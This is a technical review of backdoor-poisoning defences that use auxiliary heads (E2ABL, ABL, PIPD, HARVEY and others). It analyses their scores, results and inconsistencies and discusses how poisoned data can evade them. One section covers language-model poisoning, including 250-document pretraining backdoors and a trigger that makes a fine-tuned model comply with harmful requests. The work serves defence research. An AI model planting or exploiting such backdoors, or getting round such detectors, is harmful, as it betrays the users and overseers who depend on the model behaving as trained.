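Here $L_i$ is the example's loss at the second head in epoch $i$. A falling loss makes the score negative, so the most suspect examples have the lowest scores. With ten classes, a guess gives a loss of about 2.3. Suppose a poisoned image has losses of 2.3, 0.4 and 0.1 over three epochs, while an ordinary one has 2.3, 2.0 and 1.7:

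$$\Delta\ell_{\text{poisoned}} = \frac{0.4 - 2.3}{1} + \frac{0.1 - 0.4}{4} = -1.9 - 0.075 = -1.975$$

$$\Delta\ell_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{2.0 - 2.3}{1} + \frac{1.7 - 2.0}{4} = -0.3 - 0.075 = -0.375$$

Both losses fall by 0.3 between the second and third epochs, which adds the same small amount to each score, so the whole difference between the scores comes from the first interval. The divisors grow as 1, 4, 9 and so on, so that interval has more than 60% of the total weight however long training lasts. Right after the two-epoch warm-up, the score is just the change in loss over that interval. Although E2ABL sorts the data again every epoch, its ranking therefore depends heavily on what the second head learned at the beginning. Later training of this head probably reinforces the first ranking too, because it lowers the losses of suspect examples and doesn't directly lower the others.

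The formula can miss triggers that the head learns almost immediately. An image with losses of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03 scores only −0.055, which makes it look safer than the ordinary image above. The risk depends on when the first loss is recorded, which Jiang and colleagues don't specify. If it is recorded at the end of the first epoch, the losses for the strongest attacks might already have fallen steeply. They report finding every image with a corner patch, so their own implementation seems to avoid the problem, but another might not.

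### Attack success on images and time series

Jiang and colleagues tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10. These are the results for six of them and the average for all nine:

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | ABL | E2ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch (BadNets) | 100.0% | 3.18% | 0.17% |
| Faint second image (Blend) | 100.0% | 16.85% | 8.95% |
| Different trigger for each image (Dynamic) | 100.0% | 18.83% | 12.15% |
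| Clean-label attack (CL) | 99.81% | 0.00% | 0.18% |
| Changed image style (DFST) | 99.55% | 5.47% | 3.21% |
| Combination of ordinary features (CBA) | 89.14% | 29.28% | 25.64% |
| Average of all nine | 98.55% | 8.58% | 5.83% |

Average clean accuracy was 86.14% with E2ABL, 85.48% with ABL and 85.61% without a defence. ABL already provided most of the protection. Nearly 60% of E2ABL's further improvement came on the Blend and Dynamic attacks, and two clean-label attacks succeeded very slightly more often against E2ABL than against ABL. CBA still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Its trigger combines features that also occur in ordinary images, so a shallow head has no unusual pattern to find.

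On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, E2ABL reached 89.39% accuracy and ordinary training 89.32%, even though E2ABL still withholds 9,500 easy images from the main head in each epoch and relabels another 500, some of them wrongly. This suggests that a defender who applies E2ABL to clean data loses little accuracy, at least on this dataset. Jiang and colleagues suggest that very easy examples may do some harm, but the difference is too small to support that.

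The method also works on time series, which are sequences of measurements. On ECG5000, a set of heartbeat recordings, the average success rate of three attacks was 3.07% with E2ABL, 4.23% with ABL and 91.00% without a defence. Clean accuracy was 95.73% with E2ABL and 92.40% with ABL.

These were classification tasks, and the result may not carry over to forecasting, where a model predicts the next values in a sequence. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 defences to forecasting, including ABL but not E2ABL. In one forecasting model, the loss on poisoned sequences became about the same as on clean ones within the first few epochs. Across two attacks on traffic data, ABL and another defence based on training loss averaged 0.497, on a scale where 0.5 means no net benefit. E2ABL's score also relies on early differences in loss, so it would probably have the same difficulty.

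### Which parts of the method matter

Jiang and colleagues changed one part of E2ABL at a time and ran all nine CIFAR-10 attacks again. The table gives the average change in percentage points from the standard version:

| Change | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the relabelled examples | +8.11 | −1.53 |
| Unlearn the top 1%, as ABL does, instead of relabelling it | +0.99 | −3.53 |
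| Relabel 5% of the data instead of 1% | −2.31 | −0.42 |
| Use a separate small model instead of a second head | +1.14 | +0.02 |
| Attach the second head after stage 1 | +1.47 | +0.09 |
| Attach it after stage 3 | −0.05 | −4.95 |
| Attach it after stage 4 | +0.87 | −9.26 |

(For stage 1, the paper's table gives an average accuracy gain of 0.54 points, but the nine results listed in it average 0.09.)

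Relabelling makes the biggest difference, and not only because it gives the main head more data. Without it, the corner patch succeeded 7.72% of the time instead of 0.17%. Yet Jiang and colleagues report that the clean set contained no images with that patch by the tenth epoch. A network that had never seen the patch with the attacker's label would give triggered images that label only by ordinary error, or about 1.3% of the time if a 12% error rate were spread evenly over nine wrong classes.

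The extra success probably comes from the early epochs. Under another attack, the sorting of clean images took nearly ten epochs to settle, so the main head must have trained on some poisoned images before then. The 500 relabelled images then counteract this, because they pair the trigger with other classes.

This also explains why the new labels need not be correct. Jiang and colleagues found that between 63.0% and 88.6% were right for attacks that change labels. None were right for clean-label attacks, because the attacker's label was already the true one, yet those attacks succeeded less than 0.3% of the time. Relabelling 5% of the data, instead of the 1% used for the headline results, provides more of the antidote. It lowered CBA's success by 8.12 points, to 17.52%, and Dynamic's by 7.12 points, to 5.03%.

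Separating the two networks made the defence slightly worse against all nine attacks, by between 0.79 and 2.16 points, though the paper's table doesn't show how much results vary between runs. Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that two heads on a shared trunk learn at the same pace, while separate models diverge. A separate model is safer in one respect, because training it on poisoned data can't alter the main network, but using one gives up about one point of protection on these attacks. E2ABL takes 1.25 times as long as ordinary ResNet-34 training, but Jiang and colleagues give no figure for the two-model version.

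Jiang and colleagues found that the second head worked best about halfway through the network, and they saw the same pattern with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Placed after stage 1, it provided less protection. After stages 3 and 4, it protected almost as well as in the standard position, but clean accuracy fell sharply. They think the convolutional layers then learn too many backdoor features and too few ordinary ones.

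That explanation requires the second head's gradients to reach the trunk. If the head were detached, moving it could affect the main head only by changing which examples are held back or relabelled. The number of those examples is fixed, and attack success hardly rose, so the sorting must still have caught most of the poison. A different choice of examples alone seems unlikely to lower accuracy by nine points. The result is therefore indirect evidence that E2ABL's second head is coupled. It also shows how much coupling can reduce accuracy when a head trained on suspect data shapes most of the network.

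### Numbers that do not reconcile

Jiang and colleagues report two measures of how well the second head sorted the data at the tenth epoch. Recall is the share of poisoned images that ended up in the suspect set. Clean-set precision is the share of the clean set that is really clean. Both depend on how many poisoned images the sorting missed, so each can be calculated from the other. If recall is $r$, 10% of the data is poisoned and the clean set is 80% of the data, then

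$$\text{precision} = 1 - \frac{0.1\,(1 - r)}{0.8} = 1 - \frac{1 - r}{8}$$

A recall of 92% therefore implies a precision of 99%. For four of the nine attacks, the two reported figures imply very different numbers of missed images:

| Attack | Recall | Missed images this implies | Clean-set precision | Missed images this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 99.6% | 20 | 99.0% | 400 |
| Dynamic | 94.4% | 280 | 98.4% | 640 |
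| CBA | 91.6% | 420 | 97.2% | 1,120 |
| DFST | 99.8% | 10 | 98.8% | 480 |

All the figures are multiples of 0.2%, so they may come from samples of 500 images. Sampling error might explain the gap in the Dynamic row, but not the gaps in the other rows. The paper doesn't show which column is right. The difference matters because Jiang and colleagues write that fewer than five poisoned images in the clean set noticeably raise attack success.

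The paper also gives a poisoning rate of 10% for every attack, which is puzzling for clean-label attacks. A clean-label attack poisons only images from the target class, and each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so the whole class would carry the trigger. The second head reportedly detected all the poisoned images, so the main head would never have trained on a correctly labelled example of that class. Its accuracy could not have exceeded 90%, and reaching the reported 89.11% would have required 99% accuracy on the other nine classes. The attacks probably poisoned a smaller part of the dataset, such as 10% of the target class.

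The paper also describes the algorithm inconsistently. In the text, E2ABL relabels only the most suspect 1%, but the pseudocode relabels everything outside the clean set, which is 20% of the data. The text is more likely to be right, because the experiments with different relabelling rates use 1% as the default. Following the pseudocode would remove the attacker's target label from thousands of images, including unpoisoned images that belong to that class.

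The results for the size of the clean set also conflict with the paper's explanation. Jiang and colleagues say that a larger clean set lets in more poisoned images and so raises attack success. But when they cut the set from 80% to 70% of the data, attack success rose by 1.91 points and clean accuracy by 0.63. Their explanation would fit these changes if the set had grown, so the column may be mislabeled.

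Their account of the warm-up is the most confused part. They announce an experiment without a "warm start", but then credit a "cold start" with helping the second head separate poisoned images. They report a 6% "reduction" in attack success without the cold start, and explain that poisoned images reach the main head early and are hard to unlearn later. That would make attack success rise, not fall. The account makes sense if "cold start" means the warm-up and "reduction" means a worse result. Skipping the warm-up would then raise attack success by about six points, which fits the evidence that early contamination matters.

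### How later defences compare

E2ABL appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and apparently has no published version or independent replication. Three other successors to ABL leave it out of their comparisons. E2ABL was designed to recover original labels and train end to end, but *Mind Control through Causal Inference* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) still describes the lack of these two features as a common weakness of such defences.

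*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2024) introduced PIPD, a successor to ABL that improves the sorting by repeating it. PIPD begins with ABL's modified loss, taking the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as a poisoned sample and the 20% with the highest loss as a clean sample. At each layer, it finds the channels (the outputs of individual filters) in which the poisoned sample's highest activation most exceeds the normal range of the clean sample. It then sums each image's activations in those channels and divides the dataset into two clusters. Images in the clean cluster join the clean sample, which improves the estimate of the normal range for the next round.

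The repetition is essential. After one round, a network trained on the result still had a backdoor that worked 99.81% of the time for the corner patch and 98.73% for Blend. After three rounds, both rates were below 1%. Even when 80% of the images in its starting "poisoned" sample were clean, PIPD found more than 99.7% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 0.62% of the clean ones. E2ABL also sorts repeatedly, but new evidence counts for less in its score each time.

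HARVEY, introduced in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025), extends E2ABL's central idea by using a separate model with no shared trunk. This model is trained to be as good as possible at the backdoor and as bad as possible at everything else. It first learns from the half of the data that an ordinary model fits best, then unlearns the other half. Its own predictions determine which examples it learns and unlearns in the next round. An example is suspect if the model gives its label a probability above one half. An earlier, less specialised copy of the model is then used to recover clean images of the target class that were wrongly marked as suspect, and a new network is trained on everything judged clean.

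Without the unlearning step, an attack that slightly warps the whole image succeeded 8.14% of the time instead of 1.22%, and clean accuracy was 80.89% instead of 93.56%. E2ABL doesn't make its second head unlearn clean examples. It relies on the head being too small and shallow to learn them, which leaves easy clean images mixed with poisoned ones. HARVEY's results also show that good detection doesn't require a shared trunk, although HARVEY took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training.

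A third approach, described in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), uses CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text. An image is suspect if CLIP gives its label a very low probability, or if the network being defended learns it unusually well in the first five epochs. The second test helps to catch clean-label attacks. CLIP doesn't have to be accurate for the defense to work. With a version that classified only 7.5% of images correctly, the average attack success rate was still only 0.7%.

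The papers use different networks, attacks and poisoning rates, so their results aren't directly comparable. But each one also tested ABL, which provides a rough common reference on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | How it identifies suspect examples | What it does with them | Average attack success | ABL in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2ABL | Early fall in loss at a second head | Second head learns them; the top 1% get new labels | 5.83% | 8.58% |
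| PIPD | Unusual activations, over several rounds | Unlearns them while the network still predicts their labels | 0.43% | 2.70% |
| HARVEY (ResNet-18) | A separate model trained to have the backdoor | Leaves them out | 0.85% | 11.23% |
| CLIP-guided defence | Labels that CLIP finds unlikely; very low early loss | Unlearns them, with CLIP's predictions as a guide | 0.2% | 43.7% |

E2ABL cuts the attack success rate that remains after ABL by about a third, while the others cut it by at least five-sixths. All these figures come from the defences' own designers, and such results are often worse when others repeat the tests. PIPD let 0.43% of attacks succeed in Chen and colleagues' tests but 20.3% in Xu and colleagues'. Part of the increase comes from newer attacks that poison only the labels, but PIPD's rate against SIG, an older clean-label attack, also rose from 0.21% to 13.5%.

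ABL's results vary even more. With ABL as the defense, the warping attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 2.23% in Chen and colleagues' tests, 55.81% on the ResNet-18 that Zhao and Wressnegger used, and 81.2% in Xu and colleagues' comparison. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) had warned in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* that triggers spread over the whole image, such as those of the warping attack and Blend, are much harder to separate from clean data than patches. Jiang and colleagues did not test the warping attack.

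## How poisoned data can compromise the auxiliary head

A head that sorts training data learns from the same data it sorts, so anyone who can poison the dataset can also influence the head. "Compromised" can then mean five different things, and one of them is what the defender wants:

| What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The head learns the backdoor as planned, and the defender discards it | Measure attack success at both heads before removal: near 100% at the auxiliary head, near the ordinary error rate at the main head |
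| The head's gradients write the trigger into the trunk | Freeze the trunk, train a new main head on clean images and measure its attack success rate |
| The head misses poisoned examples, and the main head learns from them | Add a known trigger to some training examples and count how many reach the clean set |
| The head flags or relabels good examples | Run the defence on clean data and compare accuracy, class by class, with ordinary training |
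| The head stays in the finished network as an early exit | Measure attack success for the whole system with its exits switched on |

Most of these tests require knowing the trigger. Researchers know it because they poisoned the data themselves. A defender with a suspect dataset can plant their own trigger, but the result applies to the attacker's trigger only if the two behave similarly.

### A trigger left in the trunk

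Discarding a coupled head leaves behind whatever its gradients changed in the trunk.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with Trap and Replace show that a backdoor can remain in the trunk after the main head is replaced. In networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, a faint trigger still succeeded 99.99% of the time after the replacement when training omitted the reconstruction loss that protects the trunk, and 0.74% of the time when training included it.

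In that experiment the harmful gradients came from the main head. E2ABL's second head also trains on the attacker's labels, and it continues long after the main head has stopped training on most of the poisoned images. If the second head is coupled, it should train the trunk to recognize the trigger in the same way. Jiang and colleagues did not test a detached version, so their results don't show how strong the effect is.

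This kind of leakage would also help explain why relabelling matters so much in E2ABL. If the main head is never trained on images containing the trigger, nothing trains it to ignore the activations the trigger produces. The relabelled images provide that training because they show the trigger with other labels. Early contamination of the main head could explain the benefit equally well, and the published experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

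Poisoned data can still implant a backdoor when the side classifier has its own layers. The parallel branch of Zhu and colleagues shares no trunk with the main network, but both paths end in the same final classifier. When the training losses pushed the two paths' features apart but not their predictions, the corner patch still succeeded 96.84% of the time. Zhu and colleagues explain that the shared classifier can adjust in a way that keeps the backdoor working.

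They also argue that the honeypot leaves backdoor knowledge in the shallow layers, where it can affect the final answer. In the honeypot paper's own test on CIFAR-10, the two attacks succeeded 0.01% and 0.14% of the time with their branch, against roughly 9% and 11% with the honeypot. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Tang and colleagues may have counted test images that already belonged to the attacker's class, in which case even a network with no backdoor would show a success rate of about 10%.

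### Poisoned examples in the clean set

Against CBA, the hardest attack for E2ABL, the second head had detected 91.6% of the poisoned images at the tenth epoch and labeled the other 420 as clean.

Across the nine attacks, final attack success rises with the number of poisoned images the head missed, as calculated from its recall. Attack success was at most 1.87% for the five attacks where the head missed none, 3.21% with 10 missed images, 8.95% with 20, 12.15% with 280 and 25.64% with 420. This pattern is only suggestive, because the attacks differ in other ways and the paper's precision figures imply different counts. But it fits Jiang and colleagues' statement that fewer than five poisoned images in the clean set visibly raise attack success.

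Five images is surprisingly few. Li and colleagues, who designed ABL, say strong attacks on an undefended network need 50 or 100. A coupled second head could explain the difference. If it has already trained the trunk to detect the trigger, the main head only has to connect an existing feature to a label, which takes far fewer examples than learning the feature from nothing. In that case, leakage and missed examples would make each other worse. Nobody has tested this directly, but an experiment could add one, five and 50 poisoned images to the clean set, once with a coupled head and once with a detached one.

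### Good examples with bad labels

A defence that always flags the same share of the data will flag clean examples whenever less than that share is poisoned. The harm depends on what the defence does with the flagged examples. ABL maximises the loss on the 1% it isolates, and cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the damage can be large. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues measured 70.35% accuracy with ABL and 91.19% with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues found 72.72% and 89.81%. Jiang and colleagues reported a much smaller drop, from 89.32% to 88.04%. Wang and colleagues suspect that ABL's original tests used different settings for clean and poisoned data. A defender who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned can't do that.

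E2ABL relabels its top 1% instead. At the tenth epoch, between 95.2% and 100% of the images the head picked were poisoned. The new labels were less reliable, and for the two clean-label attacks all of them were wrong.

Jiang and colleagues argue that wrong labels can still break the backdoor, because they pair the trigger with classes other than the attacker's.

The argument is weaker when there are few classes. If the only classes are waterbirds and landbirds, every relabelled waterbird with a yellow square becomes a "landbird", so the square now predicts "landbird" perfectly. The defence may then have replaced the attacker's backdoor with one that triggers "landbird" instead. The attack success rate would not show this, because it counts only inputs assigned to the attacker's label.

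Zhu and colleagues report an example of this problem with the parallel branch. For one image with a corner patch, the branch predicted the attacker's class, as the defenders intended, but the main network predicted a third class, also wrong, with almost complete confidence. The usual measure counts this as a successful defence, even though an attacker who only wanted a car to miss a stop sign would have succeeded. Defenders should therefore also measure how often the main head gives triggered images their true labels.

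Average accuracy can also hide harm to a single class. With Zhu and colleagues' defence on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the attacker's target class, airplanes, was 84.4%, compared with 90.8% for a network trained on clean data. No other class lost more than 2.8 points.

### A head that stays in use

The honeypot and E2ABL's second head are safe to train on poisoned data only because the defender removes them. EarlyExodus deliberately trains an early exit to give the attacker's label. Someone might later keep such a head to save computation and let the network accept any early answer with a confidence of at least 0.8. If the head gives a photograph of a landbird with a yellow square a probability of 0.99 for "waterbird", the network accepts that answer and the photograph never reaches the clean main head. Testing the main head alone would not reveal the problem. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2022)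 showed in *Mind Your Heart* that a tampered network from an outside supplier can likewise behave normally until its user adds early exits.

### The assumed share of poison

E2ABL sets aside 20% of the data on the assumption, taken from ABL, that attackers poison less than that. Every test used a 10% poisoning rate. An attacker who could alter only a few examples would pose a very different problem, and a few may be enough to compromise a large language model.

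Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 documents but not with 100, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

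The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model. The next table gives the best that a fixed flagging rate could achieve if the head ranked every poisoned example first:

| Data | Share flagged | Amount flagged | Highest possible share of poison in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% poisoned | 1% | 500 images | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% poisoned | 20% | 10,000 images | 50% |
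| Text for the 13-billion-parameter model | 1% | 2.6 billion tokens | 0.016% |
| Text for the 13-billion-parameter model | 20% | 52 billion tokens | 0.0008% |

At the 1% rate, even a perfect ranking would flag more than 6,000 good tokens for every poisoned one. Discarding 1% of the text might be acceptable, but discarding 20% would be a serious loss. Unlearning or relabelling billions of good tokens would do more harm than discarding them.

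The methods would also need redesigning. E2ABL's score adds up changes in an example's loss between epochs, and language models usually see most of their pretraining text only about once. There are no classes to relabel either. In this attack, the poisoned text would not even have the low loss that the honeypot looks for, because the gibberish consists of random tokens, which no model can predict however well it has learned the backdoor. (The same property should make such text easy to catch with an ordinary quality filter.)

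If 100 poisoned documents are too few to create a working backdoor, then 250 spread evenly through the training text probably can't create one until at least 40% of the way through training, when the model has seen 100 of them. A monitor that runs only during the first few percent of training would therefore detect little.

A head that found 91.6% of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 21, well below the 100 that were too few for the attack to work. To get 250 past the head, the attacker would need about 3,000, which is 12 times as many but still a tiny share of the training text. This estimate assumes that the missed documents are as harmful as the rest and that the head would do as well on text as E2ABL did on images, which nobody has shown.

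Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where auxiliary heads are easier to use. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The honeypot's rule suits this setting better than a fixed share does, because it skips every example whose loss falls below a threshold, however many there are.

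Anthropic notes that the pretraining result concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can design the poison to avoid it. Three of the defences have been through tests of this kind, all run by their own designers:

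| Defence | Versions of the attack | Attack success for comparison | Attack success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot of Tang and colleagues | 4 | 90.14–100%, no defence | 7.56–24.90% |
| Trap and Replace | 3 | 84.65–93.64%, new head but no reconstruction loss | 0.68–4.56% |
| Parallel branch of Zhu and colleagues | 3 | 80.84–99.99%, apparently on the attacker's own copy | 0–1.90% |

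Jiang and colleagues report no such test for E2ABL.

Tang and colleagues tried to make poisoned and clean examples equally easy to learn, using one model and one type of trigger. One version used the fewest poisoned examples that still gave a success rate above 90% without a defence. The honeypot reduced that rate to 7.56%, about the same as for an ordinary sentence trigger, which is some evidence that it works even when few examples are poisoned. Combining the techniques raised attack success to 24.90%. An attacker who knew about the defence therefore did about three times as well as one who didn't, and a more determined attacker might do better.

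The attack on Trap and Replace aimed to place the backdoor in the trunk, the part the defence keeps. The low figures are therefore good evidence that the reconstruction loss works.

The results for the parallel branch are harder to interpret. The attacker optimised the poison on a copy of the network, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the defence's success to poor transfer, meaning that the poison lost its effect on a network with new starting weights. If so, the poison might also have failed on a new network with no defence. Training one on the same poisoned data would show whether it did, but they don't report that control.

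The defence also depends on the size of the branch, a weakness that an attacker needs no special knowledge to exploit. The standard branch for the small CIFAR-10 network has two blocks, and with it the warping attack succeeded 1.33% of the time. With one block the rate was 81.71%, and with three it was 80.41%. Clean accuracy stayed between 88.00% and 88.90%, so a defender could not tell from it that the branch was the wrong size.

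Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an attacker who knew the defence. Unlike many others, the designers of the three defences in the table considered such an attacker. The review also found that 73% of defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of papers used ImageNet. Much of the evidence for auxiliary heads also comes from CIFAR-10.

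Abad and colleagues then retested about 15 defences on other data, including Trap and Replace, whose designers had reported an average attack success rate of 4.75% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the average in the new tests was 17.5% when 20% of the data was poisoned and 26.7% when 0.5% was. The defence was less effective with less poison, which is another reason to distrust tests that use only a 10% rate. On ImageNet, it reduced clean accuracy to almost zero. Abad and colleagues kept every defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have given better results, though a defender facing an unknown attack has little information to guide tuning.

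They also repeated one experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half. A single good result against an informed attacker may therefore be partly due to luck.

### When the validation data is poisoned too

Abad and colleagues describe access to a clean set of held-out examples as a standard assumption in this field. This assumption often fails in practice, because the simplest way to get validation data is to hold back part of the training set, and that part contains the same share of poison as the rest.

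A poisoned validation set rewards the backdoor. If a fraction $\pi$ of it carries the trigger and the attacker's label, a model's measured accuracy is

$$(1-\pi)\cdot\text{clean accuracy} + \pi\cdot\text{attack success rate}$$

Applying this to Tang and colleagues' results on film reviews, with 5% of the validation set poisoned, gives:

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy on the poisoned validation set |
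|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.61% | 100% | 94.88% |
| Honeypot, threshold 0.05 | 93.57% | 34.57% | 90.62% |
| Honeypot, threshold 0.1 | 93.71% | 6.52% | 89.35% |

Someone choosing the threshold by this measure would pick 0.05, the less safe of the two, or no defence at all if that were also an option. The same problem affects the feature sieve, whose validation set determines which feature it removes.

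The table also suggests that poisoned validation data could help identify the trigger. At a threshold of 0.1, the honeypot lowers accuracy by 0.9 points on clean data and 5.5 points on the poisoned set. Most of the difference between these drops comes from reviews that only the undefended model labels as the attacker wanted. A defender can read the examples on which the two models disagree. If many share an odd word, that word is probably the trigger. Clean-label poisoning would mostly escape this check, since both models may agree on the correct label.

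### What the remedies cost

Detaching the auxiliary head is very easy to implement, but on a network with random weights, a detached head may fail to detect the trigger. Detaching also doesn't protect the trunk from poisoned examples that the auxiliary head misses. If enough of them get through, the main head's gradients will train the trunk to encode the trigger.

A separate model gives stronger isolation if it shares neither a trunk nor a final classifier with the main network, but it can still miss poison and flag good examples. In E2ABL, using a separate model reduced protection by about one point. It can also add a lot of computing time. In Zhu and colleagues' measurements, six other defences, several of which repeatedly divide the data or train more than one network, took between two and 13 times as long as ordinary training. Their own parallel branch added about a quarter to ordinary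 training time.

A small trusted dataset lets the defender choose settings safely, train a new main head and test the old one. Its size mainly affects clean accuracy. When Wang and colleagues tested Trap and Replace on CIFAR-10, attack success stayed below 1% with either 250 or 2,500 clean images, but clean accuracy rose from 72.00% with 250 to 83.31% with 1,250 and 84.01% with 2,500. On unpoisoned data, the method was still about six percentage points less accurate than ordinary training.

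Building the trusted set is the difficult part. Defenders need images whose origin they can vouch for. Inspecting the images isn't enough, because a faint or warped trigger can be invisible and clean-label poison has correct labels. A random sample won't work when poison is common, since 2,500 images would include about 250 poisoned ones at a 10% rate. Random sampling would work very well for the language models of Souly and colleagues, where poison is much rarer. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training text contains about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 2,500 has only about a 0.4% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones.

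Checking the trunk with a fresh probe takes little compute, but a probe trained to find yellow squares will probably succeed even on a safe network, such as one trained with Trap and Replace. A new main head trained on trusted images is a better check because it can reveal whether the trunk turns the square into evidence for "waterbird".

The defender can run this check without knowing the trigger. They freeze the trunk, train the new head and apply it to the examples that the auxiliary head flagged. They then examine a few dozen of the flagged photographs that show landbirds but carry the label "waterbird". If the new head classifies them as landbirds, the trunk is probably safe from that trigger. If it classifies them as waterbirds, the backdoor is in the trunk, and discarding the auxiliary head will not remove it. The check requires a trusted dataset and some human labelling, and it can't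 detect a trigger if the auxiliary head flagged none of the examples that contain it.
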